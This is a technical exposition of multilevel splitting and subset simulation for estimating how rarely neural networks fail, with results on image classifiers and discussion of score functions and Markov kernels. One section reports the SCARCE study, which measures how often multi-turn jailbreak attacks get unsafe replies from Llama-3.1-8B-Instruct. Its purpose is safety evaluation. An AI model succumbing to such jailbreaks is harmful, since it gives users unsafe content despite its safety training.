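Webb and colleagues first tried the algorithm on the small collision-detection network, for which formal verification had already settled all 500 properties. The network has 40 linear units, a layer that takes maxima over groups of those units, 19 more units and two outputs. Each property restricts the inputs to a set, and the input distribution is uniform over that set.

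They used 10,000 particles, 1,000 moves per level and a survival fraction of 0.1, which they had found to balance bias against random error. Splitting gave the right answer on all 500 properties, including an estimate of zero for each of the 328 that no input violates.

Formal verification showed whether a failure probability was zero but not how large it was, so the size of the estimates is harder to check. Splitting and plain sampling agreed closely where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure. With 10¹⁰ samples, plain sampling has an error of 10% at a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the error grows as the probability falls. Plain sampling found no violations for 8 of the violable properties, so there was nothing to compare the splitting estimates with for those properties. Webb and colleagues repeated each splitting estimate 30 times, and the results varied so little that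 the error bars barely show in their plot. The bars mark three standard errors of the average over the 30 runs, so the standard deviation of a single run is nearly twice the length of a bar.

A plain estimate took about three minutes, and a typical splitting run took about three seconds. The difference depends on using 10¹⁰ plain samples for every property, however common the violation. A violation with probability 0.01 needs only about 10,000 plain samples for a 10% error, which would take a fraction of a second. A fairer comparison is the number of network runs each method needs for the same error.

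With Webb and colleagues' settings, and assuming that the particles are independent at each level, the formulas above give these approximate figures:

| Failure probability | Relative error of splitting | Network runs, splitting | Network runs, plain sampling with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5% | 2 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7% | 4 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 8% | 6 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
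| 10⁻⁹ | 9% | 8 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

Plain sampling needs fewer runs than splitting for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁷ splitting needs about 25 times fewer runs, and at 10⁻⁹ about 1,500 times fewer. With fewer moves per level, splitting would also need fewer runs than plain sampling at some higher probabilities. The network has only six inputs, so 1,000 moves may have been more than necessary.

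### Image classifiers

The next experiments used images from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes with 3,072 values each. For both, Webb and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The random input was a correctly labelled image with each pixel value shifted by a uniform random amount of up to ε. They ran splitting on ten test images at several values of ε, again with 10,000 particles and a survival fraction of 0.1.

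They then moved to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and to a DenseNet, a much deeper image network with about two million parameters. They used 300 particles, the most that fit in the processor's memory at once. Processing the particles in several batches would allow a larger population but take longer.

| Test | Particles | Largest M | Plain samples | Time, plain sampling | Time, splitting |
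|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | about 3 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁹ | about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁹ | about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 300 | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁶ | about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

On MNIST, M = 250 gave acceptable accuracy and M = 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 needed more moves to reach the same accuracy, and Webb and colleagues connect this with its input being about four times as large. One reason is that a random step changes every pixel at once, and the chain rejects the candidate if any pixel leaves its allowed range. With more pixels, the steps have to be smaller, so a copy needs more of them to move away from its parent. On all three image sets, the estimates stabilized as M increased, and rarer failures needed larger M.

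The splitting estimates agree with plain sampling, but this comparison covers only part of the range of probabilities. With 5 × 10⁹ samples, plain sampling is accurate to 10% down to a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸. With the 5 × 10⁶ samples used for the DenseNet, this limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵, where splitting saves little or no computation. For the rarer failures that splitting is meant for, the evidence for the estimates was that they stopped changing as M grew.

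Tit and colleagues later tested the 2019 algorithm at a smaller probability. They took an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units and shifted each pixel of one image by up to 0.15. A very large run of their own gradient method, with 4,096 particles, 200 moves per level and 200 repetitions, estimated the failure probability as about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Webb and colleagues' code gave estimates far below this at M = 20, but they rose steadily with M and matched the large run's estimate from M = 500 upwards. So the 2019 algorithm can give the right answer for a probability too small for plain sampling to estimate, provided M is in the range that Webb and colleagues recommended for MNIST. The gradient method needed only about ten moves per level, and its estimates varied much less.

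The errors at small M were all underestimates. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, no matter how little the level has risen. When the copies stay close to their parents, the top tenth scores only slightly higher than before, so the run needs more rounds to reach the failure threshold and the estimate ends up too low. If the particles stop making progress altogether, the estimate drops below the floor and the run reports zero.

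### Positive estimates and zeros

Tit and colleagues found a false zero on a larger network, ResNet18, a standard photograph classifier with about 11 million parameters. They added noise of up to 0.01 per pixel value to one image. With their own methods, they estimated a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, or about 11 failures in a billion plain samples. Webb and colleagues' code returned zero, even with the largest M and N tested. It used at most 512 particles, compared with 10,000 in the MNIST runs and 300 in the DenseNet runs.

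The zero is wrong. A positive estimate requires at least one particle that fails, so the network can certainly fail, even if 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ is inaccurate. Webb and colleagues treat a zero as only statistical evidence. Their method correctly gave zero on all 328 safe collision properties, which shows that this evidence can be good for a small network with six inputs.

Only a verifier can prove that failures are impossible or rarer than some bound. Some verifiers address probabilities, but the experiments in *BaB-prob* (2025) test whether a network keeps its answer under random noise at least 95% of the time, while splitting is meant for much rarer failures.

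The 2021 test with an error rate also gave false passes. Tit and colleagues applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to steer away from other aircraft. They checked five properties for each network, or 225 cases in total. A formal verifier found 107 cases safe and 112 unsafe, and did not resolve the other six. The splitting test, with two particles, 40 moves per round and a critical value of 10⁻⁵⁰, passed all 107 safe cases and 9 of the 112 unsafe ones.

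Tit and colleagues attribute these errors to a critical value that was still too high, meaning that the failures were rarer than 10⁻⁵⁰. This is hard to believe for networks with five inputs. Each side of a roughly cubic failure region with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ would be 10⁻¹⁰ of the width of the input set, which is too fine for 32-bit numbers to resolve. Unless the failure regions were extremely thin, the two particles more likely moved towards high scores in a part of the input set with no failures. The theoretical error rate of 1% or 0.1% applies only when replacements are perfect draws, and a replacement made by 40 moves from the one remaining particle may be far from that. Ten repetitions of the whole test gave the same decisions, so repeating it would not have revealed the nine errors.

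## Choosing the score function

Splitting ranks the particles by score and copies the highest, so the score determines which inputs a run explores. Many scores can define the same failures and in principle give the same failure probability, but the error of the estimate can differ greatly between them.

### What splitting needs from a score

Ideally, the score reaches the threshold τ on every failing input and on no others. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Gozzo, 2025), which uses the method to price financial options that rarely pay out, points out that some harmless inputs may also reach τ, as long as every failure does. The user then checks what fraction of the final particles really fail and multiplies the estimate by it. If 200 of the final 1,000 particles fail, the factor is 0.2. A score below τ on a failing input is a more serious error, because the run never counts that failure.

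Scores must also differ between inputs that do not fail, because splitting uses them to choose which inputs to copy. A higher score should mean a higher probability of reaching failure, either by continuing the simulation from its current state (trajectory splitting) or by applying kernel moves to the input (static splitting).

In trajectory splitting, only the condition on failures affects whether the estimate is correct on average. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018) state this result in *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* for any score that meets the looser condition, provided that the run always ends. A poor score makes the estimate vary more between runs.

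### Pass/fail scores, ties and plateaus

The simplest score is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. This score allows no useful intermediate levels, so splitting with fixed levels has a single factor and becomes plain Monte Carlo. The adaptive algorithm does worse. With N = 1,000 particles and ρ = 0.1, it sets the level at the 100th highest score, which is 0 if fewer than 100 particles fail. All particles score at least 0, so the surviving share is 1 and the estimate stays at 1. The kernel then moves the particles through the input distribution without restriction, and the run ends only if at least 100 of them fail at the same time.

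A coarse score can cause the same problem. Suppose a language model grades replies for harmfulness from 1 to 10 and gives 99% of them a 1. The 100th highest of 1,000 grades is then 1, and the algorithm gets stuck in an endless loop. Bréhier and Lelièvre instead discard every particle tied at the lowest score and multiply the estimate by the share strictly above it. About ten particles then survive and the run continues, but a factor based on ten survivors has a relative error of about 32%. If all the particles are on a plateau, a region of inputs with equal scores, their algorithm stops, and it returns zero if none of the particles fails, even when the true failure probability is positive.

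Smaller ties do less harm. If 300 of 1,000 particles share the highest score, the level is set at that score and 300 survive instead of 100. The estimate is still right if the program counts the survivors and multiplies by 0.3, as Webb and colleagues' algorithm does. A program that always multiplies by 0.1 would make the estimate a third of what it should be.

In the grading example, the grading model assigns a probability to each of the ten grades, and the average grade weighted by these probabilities differs for nearly every reply. Sorting by grade first and by this weighted average second removes nearly all ties without changing which replies count as failures.

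### The ideal score

The best score for trajectory splitting is the probability that a simulation will fail given its present state. Physicists and chemists call this the committor function. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, derived the error of the version that replaces one particle at a time, for a large number of particles N. Dividing their variance by p² and rearranging gives

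(relative error)² ≈ (1/N) × [ln(1/p) + 2 ∫ c(ℓ)² dℓ].

Here ℓ is ln(1/P), where P is the probability of reaching a given level. It runs from 0 at the start to ln(1/p) at failure. At each level, c is the standard deviation of the chance of failing among simulations that have just reached that level, divided by the mean. With the committor as the score, all simulations at a level have the same chance of failing, so c is zero and only ln(1/p) remains.

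In the linear test case, where p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, ln(1/p) is about 15, and 1,000 particles give an error of 12% with the ideal score. If at every level half of the simulations have no chance of failing and the other half have twice the average chance, then c = 1 and the error rises to 21%. If only one simulation in a hundred has any chance, c² = 99 and the error is about 170%. A single run's final estimate would not reveal the larger error, because the particles reach each level just as they would with a good score.

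Cérou and colleagues also give the worst-case variance, about 2p(1 − p)/N, which is twice that of plain sampling with N samples. They contrast this with importance sampling, where the variance can be infinite. The bound is weak for rare events. With p = 10⁻⁷ and N = 1,000, it allows a standard deviation 141 times the true probability, in which case most runs would give estimates far too low.

*Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) reports the problem in systems with only two variables. With a poor score, the variance peaked when the system switched from one regime to another, and the estimate converged much more slowly than usual as the number of particles grew. Using the committor as the score removed both effects.

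The committor is almost never available. Its value at the starting point is p, so knowing it would make the simulation unnecessary. Cérou and colleagues note that finding it usually means solving a partial differential equation, which is harder than estimating p. *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* treats a known committor only as a theoretical benchmark.

The linear test case is an exception. In its trajectory form, if the running total is x after k of the 100 numbers, the chance of failing is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (5 − x)/√(1 − k/100). With a total of 2.5, that chance is about 1 in 1,600 after 40 numbers and about 1 in 10¹⁵ after 90. Using the running total alone as the score would rate these two cases equally, so a good score for an unfinished simulation also has to depend on how much time is left.

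In static splitting, the score matters because each replacement comes from a kernel that starts at a survivor. If replacements were independent draws from above the level, any two scores with the same failure event and no ties would give the same error, since the algorithm uses only the ranking. A good score places the particles where a moderate number of moves can take them to a failure. If the score instead leads them towards high-scoring inputs from which the moves cannot reach a failure, the algorithm can miss a failure region entirely.

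### Two scores for one event

Bréhier and Lelièvre compared two scores on a simple random process. The process starts at 0, receives random pushes at every instant, and tends to drift back to 0. The rare event is a value above 3.2 at time 8, which has a probability of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶.

One option is to score a simulation by the highest value it has reached. Every simulation that ends above 3.2 must have crossed 3.2 at some point, but only about 1% of those that cross are still above it at the end. Another option works the same way below 3.2, but above 3.2 the score is the fraction of the total time that has passed. A simulation that is above 3.2 at time 6 therefore scores 0.75, and only one that is above 3.2 at the end, time 8, scores 1. With this score, splitting continues after the first crossing and favours simulations that are above 3.2 late.

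Each score had 10,000 runs with 100 particles. The relative errors below follow from the variances they reported:

| Score | Average estimate | Relative error of one run | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | 3.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 162% | 57% |
| Value, then time | 2.98 × 10⁻⁶ | 134% | 0% |
| Committor (theory) | 3.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 36% | |

Both averages are close to the true value, but a single run with the first score would probably give zero. The second score avoids false zeros, though its error is still nearly four times that of the committor.

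The gap between a practical score and the ideal one widens as the event becomes rarer. Bréhier and Lelièvre also tested a point that moved at random with no drift, where the event was that it ended more than 1 away from zero. They used the score with time and 100 particles throughout, and made the event rarer by weakening the random motion. The variance was 1.1 times the ideal when p was 0.32, 4.5 times at 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, 23 times at 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ and over 500 times at 3 × 10⁻¹³. A score that works well at probabilities large enough to check by plain sampling may therefore work much worse at the probability of interest.

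Since both scores give estimates that are correct on average, Bréhier and Lelièvre suggest running splitting with each and checking whether the confidence intervals overlap. This takes twice as much computing and can reveal a large error in one of the estimates.

### Logit margins and softmax probabilities

The usual score for an image classifier is the logit margin, which Webb and colleagues used in their digit example. It is the highest logit among the other classes minus the original class's logit. Ties are rare because logits usually change a little whenever the image does.

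Classifiers normally convert logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The score can also be defined as the highest probability among the other classes minus the probability of the original class. This score also reaches zero exactly when the label changes. With two classes and a margin m, it equals tanh(m/2), which increases with m, so in exact arithmetic the margin and the probability score would rank all images the same way and give identical runs.

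When the margin is below about −17, the original class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the score becomes −1. Images with margins of −20 and −30 then have the same score. If this happens for every starting particle, all the scores are tied and the algorithm stalls, as it does with a pass/fail score. In 16-bit arithmetic, the ties start at a margin of about −8. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities equals the logit margin, so using it as the score avoids these ties, as long as the program computes the logarithms directly from the logits.

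With more than two classes, the original class's probability alone is a bad score, because a lower probability doesn't always mean that an image is closer to failure. Suppose the network assigns the original class a probability of 0.40 on one image and splits the rest evenly among nine other classes, at about 0.07 each. On another image, it assigns 0.45 to the original class and 0.44 to a single rival. The second image is much closer to failure, with a logit margin of −0.02 compared with −1.8 for the first, but ranking by the original class's probability would put the first image ahead.

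The same idea extends to other properties of a network's output. Webb and colleagues describe encoding each safety property of the ACAS Xu aircraft-avoidance networks as a function that reaches zero when the network violates it. The score can be the smallest of several conditions' margins if a violation requires all of them at once, or the largest if any one is enough. Temporal-logic scores apply this rule to conditions that extend over time, such as a car staying in its lane throughout a drive.

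### Distances and judge models

Vehicle simulations usually use the reversed distance to an unsafe set, such as a collision, as the score. This score varies smoothly and can be computed without knowledge of the network, but distance alone can be far from the committor. Suppose two cars are each 10 metres from a stationary pedestrian and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 5 metres per second needs 1.6 metres to stop, and one travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres. Both have the same score, but only the faster car is certain to hit the pedestrian if it stays on course.

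A better score for an unfinished drive is the stopping distance minus the remaining distance. This is −8.4 for the slow car and 15 for the fast one. Every collision scores at least 0, because the remaining distance is zero at impact. Some drives that reach a score of 0 still end safely, for example because the pedestrian steps back, so the user has to count the actual collisions at the end.

For language models, the score often comes from a judge, a second model that reads a reply and estimates the probability q that it is unsafe. Most ordinary replies get a probability very close to 0, and many may round to the same value. Using the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), spreads these probabilities out without changing their order. A failure threshold of q = 0.80 corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39.

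The judge also makes mistakes, and splitting finds these as readily as real failures. If a model gives a harmful reply once in a million tries and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, about ten of every eleven flagged replies are harmless. People can read a sample of the final replies and multiply the estimate by the fraction that are really harmful. This does not correct for harmful replies that the judge misses, because the run does not return them. Half-written replies are even harder to judge, and some researchers instead use scores based on the language model's hidden states, its internal numerical representations.

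### Learning the score from data

When no natural score exists, one can learn a score from examples. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) uses recorded trajectories to estimate the committor, which is the chance of failure from a given state, and then uses that estimate as the score. The results can be more precise than with a hand-made score, but the method needs enough data to estimate the committor for many states.

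*SCARCE*, published in June 2026, replaces the hand-made score of subset simulation with a position in an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input, arranged so that similar inputs have similar lists. The method works as follows:

1. Collect labelled examples of failures and non-failures, and compute their embeddings.
2. Choose a "ruler", a formula that turns an embedding into a single number that rises towards the failures. One ruler measures the position along the line from the average non-failure to the average failure. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the distance to the cluster of failures, with each direction scaled by how much the cluster varies in it.
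3. Run subset simulation with this number as the score.

The ruler works only if failures and non-failures lie in different parts of the embedding space. Using it also redefines failure as a ruler score above a threshold, which may not match real failures. A positive estimate therefore no longer proves that the network can fail, unless someone checks the final particles on the network itself.

#### Handwritten digits

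The first test used altered images of handwritten digits. After screening 13 score functions on 50 images, the team ran the best five on another 100 and compared them with plain sampling of a million altered versions of each image. Plain sampling gave an average failure probability of 4.03 × 10⁻³, and the five score functions gave averages between 4.02 and 4.03 × 10⁻³. A traditional subset simulation gave 9.6 × 10⁻³, with a mean absolute error 400 to 500 times larger than that of the five score functions.

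This test is limited because the failures were common and the score functions needed about 660,000 to 715,000 queries per image. Plain sampling with 660,000 samples would have an error of about 2% at this probability, so the test could not show a benefit over plain sampling.

The baseline was also weak. Its settings came from a method for testing explanations of classifiers' decisions, and its estimate was 2.4 times too high, which *SCARCE* attributes to a badly set threshold. Webb and colleagues used a logit margin and closely matched plain sampling at such probabilities, so the large improvement over this baseline does not show that embeddings beat a good hand-made score.

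The agreement with plain sampling is also suspiciously close. For an image with a failure probability of 0.004, an estimate from a million samples has a standard error of 6 × 10⁻⁵, but the best score function's average difference from plain sampling was only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Perhaps a few images with much higher failure probabilities accounted for most of the failures. The two methods may also have shared samples, since the plain sampling run generated the dataset.

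#### Jailbreak rates

The second test estimated how often a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives an unsafe reply to users who try to jailbreak it, meaning to get around its safety training. Another model generated the attacks in conversations of up to 20 turns, starting from 2,016 harmful and benign requests. A reply counted as a jailbreak if the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gave it a probability above 0.80 of being unsafe. The embeddings came from the judge's last hidden layer and were compressed from 4,096 numbers to 64.

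No ruler matched the judge's verdicts exactly, so *SCARCE* estimates the probability A that a conversation scores above the ruler's threshold and then corrects it:

jailbreak probability = A × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of conversations above the threshold that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks above the threshold. Both are estimated from labelled examples. If A = 2 × 10⁻⁴, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.75, the corrected probability is A × precision / recall = 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

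The rulers differed widely. These are the mean relative errors of the best version of each, over five turns of conversation and attacker shares η from 0.1% to 10%:

| Ruler | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| Position along the direction of greatest variation | 2.6% |
| Position from the average non-failure to the average failure | 2.8% |
| Fisher discriminant (a direction chosen to separate the two groups) | 17% |
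| Mahalanobis distance to the failures | 57% |
| Logistic regression (a trained linear classifier) | 115% |
| Second ruler's direction rotated by 90° | 4,000% |

On the digits, the rotated direction was the most accurate score function, and the Mahalanobis distance was among the best five. The Mahalanobis distance did badly on the judge's embeddings because 56 of the 64 dimensions were almost entirely noise, which its scaling magnified. Its estimate stayed at about 0.7 of the reference when the number of samples rose from 20,000 to 500,000.

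Logistic regression separated attacks from ordinary conversations best by a standard measure, yet its error was large. When one user in a thousand is an attacker, there are 999 ordinary conversations for every attack, so the estimate roughly doubles if an ordinary conversation is just a thousandth as likely as an attack to cross the threshold. *SCARCE* therefore proposes choosing score functions by a measure that penalises high scores on ordinary conversations. This measure's ranking of six score functions agreed fairly well with their actual errors (a rank correlation of 0.83), but six is too few for strong evidence, and *SCARCE* calls the result preliminary.

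The 2.6% error is measured against a reference value, which is η times the share of the corpus that the judge labelled as jailbreaks at each turn. This reference is uncertain by about 28%, and *SCARCE* says that it is not a ground truth. The precision and recall also come from the judge's labels on data from the target distribution, so the estimate and the reference agree partly by construction.

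The jailbreaks in this test were also rare only because of the factor η, since between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded. About 1,000 attacked conversations would be enough to estimate a 10% success rate to within a tenth of its value, and multiplying that estimate by η would give the same quantity without splitting. Splitting would be more useful for rare unsafe replies to ordinary users, but in this experiment they are assumed to contribute almost nothing.

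The score function and its threshold carried over to a second set of attacks, generated by a different method, but the precision and recall did not. At η = 10⁻³, the estimate was 42% too low with the old precision and recall, and measuring them again on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9%. A service that faces a new kind of attack would therefore need newly labelled jailbreaks to get a reliable estimate.

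*SCARCE* also proves that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability that the ruler's score crosses its threshold. The proof assumes that each level's estimated factor is, on average, no higher than the true one. The bound does not rule out estimates that are far too low, which are the more dangerous error when judging whether a system is safe.

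## Choosing the Markov chain that moves the particles

After each level, copies of the surviving particles refill the population, and the kernel has to move these copies apart. If it did not move them at all, then in the linear test case with 1,000 particles and a survival fraction of 0.1, the first round would keep 100 distinct inputs, the second about ten of these, and the third about one. From then on, every particle would be a copy of the best of the original thousand inputs, which typically scores about 3.2. All the scores would tie, and the run would loop forever with its estimate stuck near 10⁻³.

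A kernel that moves the copies only slightly gives estimates that are too low, as in the MNIST runs with small M. A better kernel can still leave the samples correlated, which makes the estimate vary more between runs. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, measure this with a number γ. In subset simulation, where every step of a chain counts as a sample, the error of one estimated factor p_k is

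(relative error)² = (1 − p_k)/(N p_k) × (1 + γ).

Without γ, this is the formula for plain sampling. γ is a weighted sum of the correlations between whether one sample in a chain reaches the next level and whether a later sample in that chain does. N samples give the same precision as N/(1 + γ) independent ones. If γ were 3 at every level after the first, the error in the seven-round example would rise from 24% to 45%. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats separate chains as independent when some of them start from related survivors.

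### Random-walk moves in many dimensions

The simplest kernel is random-walk Metropolis, which adds noise to every coordinate at once:

x′ = x + σz,

where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ is the step size. The chain accepts x′ with probability min(1, f(x′)/f(x)) if s(x′) ≥ L, and otherwise stays at x.

Random-walk Metropolis, which proposes a move by adding Gaussian noise to a particle, works well only with a few inputs. A particle with d standard normal inputs has a squared distance from the centre of about d. Adding noise with σ = 1 raises this to about 2d, which lowers the density by a factor of about e^(d/2). With 100 inputs the factor is about e⁵⁰, so the chain rejects almost every candidate before checking whether it reaches the level.

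The remedy is to take smaller steps as d grows. Zuev and colleagues cite Gelman, Roberts and Gilks, who found that the best step size for standard normal inputs is about 2.4/√d, at which the chain accepts about 23% of candidates. With a single input, the best acceptance rate is 44%. But small steps make the chain slow. *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* (Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues, 2015) gives the chain's efficiency as 0.331/d, so one independent draw is worth about 3d steps, or 300 steps for 100 inputs and about 2,400 for a 784-pixel image.

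The density ratio and the level check are separate conditions on each step, so the program can check the density ratio first, which takes almost no compute, and run the network only on candidates that pass. This does not change the chain's behaviour. At an acceptance rate of 23%, it avoids about three quarters of the network runs, but a program that scores particles in batches has to regroup them to benefit.

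### Moving one coordinate at a time

Au and Beck's component-wise rule, also called the modified Metropolis algorithm, avoids the collapse by testing the density of each coordinate separately. It requires the coordinates to be independent under the input distribution, with densities f₁, …, f_d. One move goes as follows:

1. For each coordinate k, draw a proposal ξ_k = x_k + σz_k.
2. Set x′_k = ξ_k with probability min(1, f_k(ξ_k)/f_k(x_k)), and otherwise leave x′_k = x_k.
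3. Run the network once on the complete candidate x′. Move there if s(x′) ≥ L, and otherwise stay at x.

With standard normal inputs and σ = 1, about 70% of the coordinates change at each step regardless of the input dimension d, and the chance that none changes shrinks geometrically with d. *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014) reports that the rule works well with 1,000 to 10,000 inputs, where the ordinary Metropolis rule rejects essentially every proposal.

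The candidate must still pass the level check, which becomes harder as the level rises. Zuev and colleagues studied two examples with 1,000 normal inputs. In the first, failure meant lying outside a large ball, and the second was the same kind of linear problem as the test case here. The best σ fell from level to level and settled at about 0.3 in the first example and 0.4 in the second. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, using the best σ at every level instead of σ = 1 reduced the relative error by about a fifth. Getting the same reduction with σ = 1 would take about 56% more samples.

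The best σ differed between problems, and at high levels the error was sensitive to the choice of σ. The error was much less sensitive to the acceptance rate near its best value, so Zuev and colleagues recommend choosing a σ that gives an acceptance rate between 30% and 50%. The error also rose very rapidly as σ approached zero, so a step that is somewhat too large is safer than one that is too small.

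### The Crank–Nicolson move

For standard normal inputs, there is a simpler kernel that needs no density check. Papaioannou and colleagues introduced it to subset simulation as "conditional sampling", and statisticians also know it as the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson move. The candidate is

x′ = √(1 − b²) x + b z,

where b is between 0 and 1. The chain moves to x′ if s(x′) ≥ L and otherwise stays at x.

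The candidate shrinks x slightly towards the centre before adding noise. If x follows a standard normal distribution, each coordinate of x′ has variance (1 − b²) + b² = 1, so x′ follows the same distribution. The pair (x, x′) also has the same joint distribution as (x′, x), so the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance ratio is exactly 1 and only the level check remains. Papaioannou and colleagues note that researchers had already used the same proposal for Gaussian process models, which are probability distributions over functions.

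In the linear test case, the effect on the score does not depend on d. The new score is √(1 − b²) times the old one plus b times a standard normal number. Take a level of 4 and a particle that scores 4.2:

| b | Average score of the candidate | Chance of staying above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 4.01 | 51% |
| 0.6 | 3.36 | 14% |

With b = 0.1, the chain accepts nearly every candidate but barely moves. Raising b to 0.6 makes the moves larger, but the chain then rejects six out of seven candidates.

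Papaioannou and colleagues compared kernels on a linear problem with a known failure probability, using 1,000 samples per level and 500 repeated runs. With five inputs or fewer, the new move gave a smaller error than the component-wise rule. With more inputs, the two errors were about equal, so the main advantage of the fixed version in high dimension is its simplicity.

They also tested a shortcut that keeps drawing proposals until one passes the density check, so the chain never stays in place because of a rejection at that check. This breaks the balance between moves in opposite directions, so the chain no longer follows the right distribution. The resulting estimates were biased, and the bias tended to grow with the number of inputs and the rarity of the failure. The other kernels in the comparison had essentially no bias.

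The move also works for inputs that are not normal if they can be written as a function of normal ones. For uniform pixel noise between −ε and ε, Tit and colleagues use ε(2Φ(x) − 1), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Since Φ(x) is uniform between 0 and 1, the result is uniform over the allowed range. The kernel moves x, and the network receives the transformed noise, which always stays within the range.

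### What a gradient can add

All the kernels so far propose moves without using the direction that raises the score. For a neural network, finding this direction takes little compute, because backpropagation computes the gradient of the score with respect to every input in one backward pass.

The Langevin move uses the gradient of the logarithm of the target density π, plus noise:

x′ = x + h∇ln π(x) + √(2h) z,

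where h sets the step size. The proposal is not symmetric, so the acceptance probability is the full Metropolis-Hastings one, min(1, π(x′)g(x | x′)/(π(x)g(x′ | x))). The Hamiltonian move takes several gradient steps before deciding. It treats the particle as a ball on a surface with height U(x) = −ln π(x), gives it a random momentum q drawn from a standard normal distribution, and repeats the following steps, where δ is a small time step:

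1. Change the momentum to q − ½δ∇U(x).
2. Move the position to x + δq.
3. Change the momentum again to q − ½δ∇U(x), using the new position.

After n repetitions, the chain accepts the end point with probability min(1, e^(H₀ − H₁)), where H₀ and H₁ are the values of the total energy H = U(x) + |q|²/2 at the start and the end. An exact simulation would conserve energy and accept every move, so rejections only correct for the finite time step. With n = 1, this is the Langevin move with h = δ²/2.

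In ordinary splitting, the target π at each level is the input distribution f cut off at L. Above L, ln π equals ln f plus a constant, so neither move uses the gradient of the score. For normal inputs, the gradient of ln π is −x, which pulls the particle towards the centre and so, in the linear test case, towards the cut-off. Parulekar and Liu use a Langevin move of this kind on a language model's internal activations, where the gradient keeps the activations realistic and only the levels push them towards failure.

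### Replacing the hard threshold

Tit and colleagues found a way to use the network's gradient in the method they published in 2023. They replace the cut-off with a penalty that becomes steeper during the run. With failure at a score of zero, the penalty V(x) is 0 for a failing input and −s(x) for any other, which is how far the input falls short of failure. The target distribution is proportional to

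f(x) e^(−βV(x)).

At β = 0 this is the input distribution, and as β → ∞ it approaches the input distribution restricted to failures. Let Z(β) be the average of e^(−βV(X)) over the input distribution. Then Z(0) = 1, and Z(β) approaches the failure probability p as β → ∞. For β < β′, the ratio Z(β′)/Z(β) is the average of e^(−(β′−β)V) over the distribution at β. The product of these ratios over successive values of β replaces the product of survival fractions.

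A run starts with N random inputs, β = 0 and an estimate of 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Give each particle the weight e^(−(β′−β)V), choosing β′ so that the effective sample size is a set share of N. This size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and measures how many equally weighted particles the population is worth.
2. Multiply the estimate by the average weight.
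3. Keep each particle with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. Replace the others with copies of random survivors.
4. Apply M Hamiltonian or Langevin moves to each particle, with the distribution at β′ as the target.
5. If enough of the particles now fail, multiply the estimate by the share that fail and stop.

A particle whose score is 2 below the failure threshold has a weight of 0.37 when β rises by 0.5, so it often survives. Hard-threshold splitting would either keep or discard it. For standard normal inputs, each gradient step pushes a particle in the direction −x + β∇s(x) until it fails. The −x term keeps the input plausible, and the β∇s(x) term raises the score.

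In the linear test case, the target at β has the shape of a bell curve centred on β instead of 0 for scores below 5, so the whole population drifts upwards as β rises. At β = 5, the running estimate should be 2.15 × 10⁻⁶ and about 13% of the particles fail, which gives 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ as before. Reaching β = 5 takes about 12 steps with an effective sample size of 85% at each step, and about 22 with 95%. The hard-threshold version needed six rounds of moves. Tit and colleagues found that 80% to 95% was a good compromise, but they had no theory for choosing a value and suggest tuning it for each network.

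### Results on image classifiers

Tit and colleagues compared Hamiltonian moves, Langevin moves, the Crank–Nicolson move with the same penalty, and the hard-threshold code of Webb and colleagues. They tested three networks, one at two noise levels. In each case, they added uniform noise of up to ε to a correctly classified image.

| Network | ε | Reference failure probability | Hard-threshold splitting |
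|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | far too low until M = 500 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | too low at small M, closer as M grows |
| MobileNetV2, 3.4 million parameters | 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | too low, especially at small M |
| ResNet18 | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | zero |

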